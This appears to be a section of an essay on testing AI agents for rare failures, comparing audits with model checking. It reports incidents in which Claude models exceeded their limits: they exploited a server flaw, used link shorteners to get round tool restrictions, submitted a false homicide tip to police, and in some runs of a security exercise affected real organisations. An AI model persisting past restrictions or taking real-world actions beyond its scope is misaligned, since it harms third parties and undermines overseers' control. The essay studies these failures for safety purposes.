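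Jones and colleagues mention another kind of false alarm, in which an optimizer may find a prompt that does cause the behaviour but is so strange that no user would ever send it. They also used their forecasts to choose between spending a fixed attack budget on many queries from a cheap language model or on fewer from a better one. Using the forecasts, they chose the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two differed by a factor of more than 100.

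### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

A test can also trigger a failure without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

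One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", though the page contained no description.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
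| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its account |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) is the source for the date Anthropic found the tip. The police had not known about the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they searched their records after Anthropic contacted them and found that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

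Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its account to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false homicide tip Claude sent to Philadelphia police looks more like the result of a gap in its instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. To rule out the tip, an engineer writing the list would have had to anticipate a murder tip line or think of a general rule that covered one.

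Choosing pages at random reached a situation that nobody would have thought to test, but the checking of the results failed. Similarly, existing tests of the Microsoft consensus protocol had triggered a serious bug but passed because they did not check for it. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

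The break-ins also took a long time to find. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. That scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The murder tip, a milder failure, was found even later.

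*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, includes a warning that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. A count of known failures is therefore a lower limit on the actual number.

### Compared with model checking

Like model checking, these searches target unlikely cases instead of relying on chance to produce them. TLC, for example, tries a crash at every point the specification allows. The searches also return a concrete example that an engineer can study, as model checking does, except for activation extrapolation, which produces only a number.

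An audit transcript of a failure is less useful than a counterexample trace. Each step in a TLC trace follows from a line of the specification, so the engineer can usually see which line to change and then repeat the whole search. A repeated search showed that the first proposed fix for an S3 bug did not work. An audit transcript records what the language model did, but it doesn't show which of the model's billions of parameters to change. After retraining, the model may behave well in the same scenario but still fail in a similar one.

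A specification also lists every step the system can take. The one for DynamoDB's replication protocol was only 939 lines long. A language model has an exact rule for its next step too, but the rule is the whole network, which gives almost every token in its vocabulary some chance of coming next. A model checker ignores probability, so it would report that the language model can produce any text, including harmful text. That is true but doesn't help engineers, who need to know how often a failure happens.

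A model checker can finish its search because it merges histories that lead to the same state. A language model works from the whole text of the conversation so far, so two conversations that differ by one word are different states, and their histories stay separate, as with the shared log in the first section's example. Researchers could treat conversations with the same meaning as equal, but they could then miss failures, because a small change of wording is often what turns a refusal into an answer.

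Language models also lack an agreed invariant to check. Wu and Hilton propose making a vague property such as "writes buggy code" precise by defining it as the event that GPT-4 answers "yes" when given the code and asked whether it has bugs. A program can then evaluate the property. But the property now describes GPT-4's answers, so an extensive enough search may find code that GPT-4 misjudges instead of code that is wrong.

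Finally, a model checker stops when it has no states left to explore, but an audit has no such stopping point. If an auditor runs 10,000 scenarios and finds no failures, the 3/*n* bound does not apply, because the scenarios are not a random sample of real use. They are probably much harder than real use in some respects, and they may leave out whole areas of it. A clean audit is a good sign if earlier audits by the same method caught most of the failures that eventually became known, but it does not give a failure rate.

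### Fixed seeds and saved states

Running agents in a simulated environment can recover part of what is missing. Much of the difficulty is that identical tests can end differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a security exercise 43 times with the language model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of missing the behavior.

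Software can make such runs repeatable. The program that picks each token uses pseudo-random numbers, so the same seed produces the same choices, provided the arithmetic is also identical each time. If the files, websites and other agents are simulated, engineers can also save the full state at any moment and restart from there. Deterministic simulation at AWS gives engineers similar control over ordinary programs.

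Anthropic used restarts to study the three break-ins it had reported in July. Researchers went back to a point in a transcript, sometimes edited the evidence the language model had received, and reran the model from there several times. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when given hints that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model had originally stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real, but it kept going on most reruns, so the original transcript alone would have been misleading.

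Saved states could also help measure rare failures. If one run in 100 reaches a dangerous situation and one in 100 of those ends in disaster, a tester needs about 10,000 full runs to expect a single disaster. If the tester can recognize the dangerous situation, they could save the runs that reach it and restart from there, estimating both probabilities from a few thousand shorter runs. Parulekar and Liu's stages apply the same idea to a network's activations rather than an agent's actions.

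Restarting still leaves the search incomplete, because ten alternatives at each of 20 actions already give 10²⁰ runs, and the search can't merge runs whose text differs. A fixed seed makes one run repeatable but doesn't show what happens in the others. A model checker can, however, merge states of the simulated files and permissions, so engineers can still search the software around the language model exhaustively.

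The simulation also has to be convincing, because a language model may act differently, for better or worse, if the text it receives reveals that its surroundings are artificial. A database server, by contrast, executes the same instructions whether its network is real or simulated. Researchers can get a realistic starting point by restarting from the transcript of a real incident, but only after the failure has happened.
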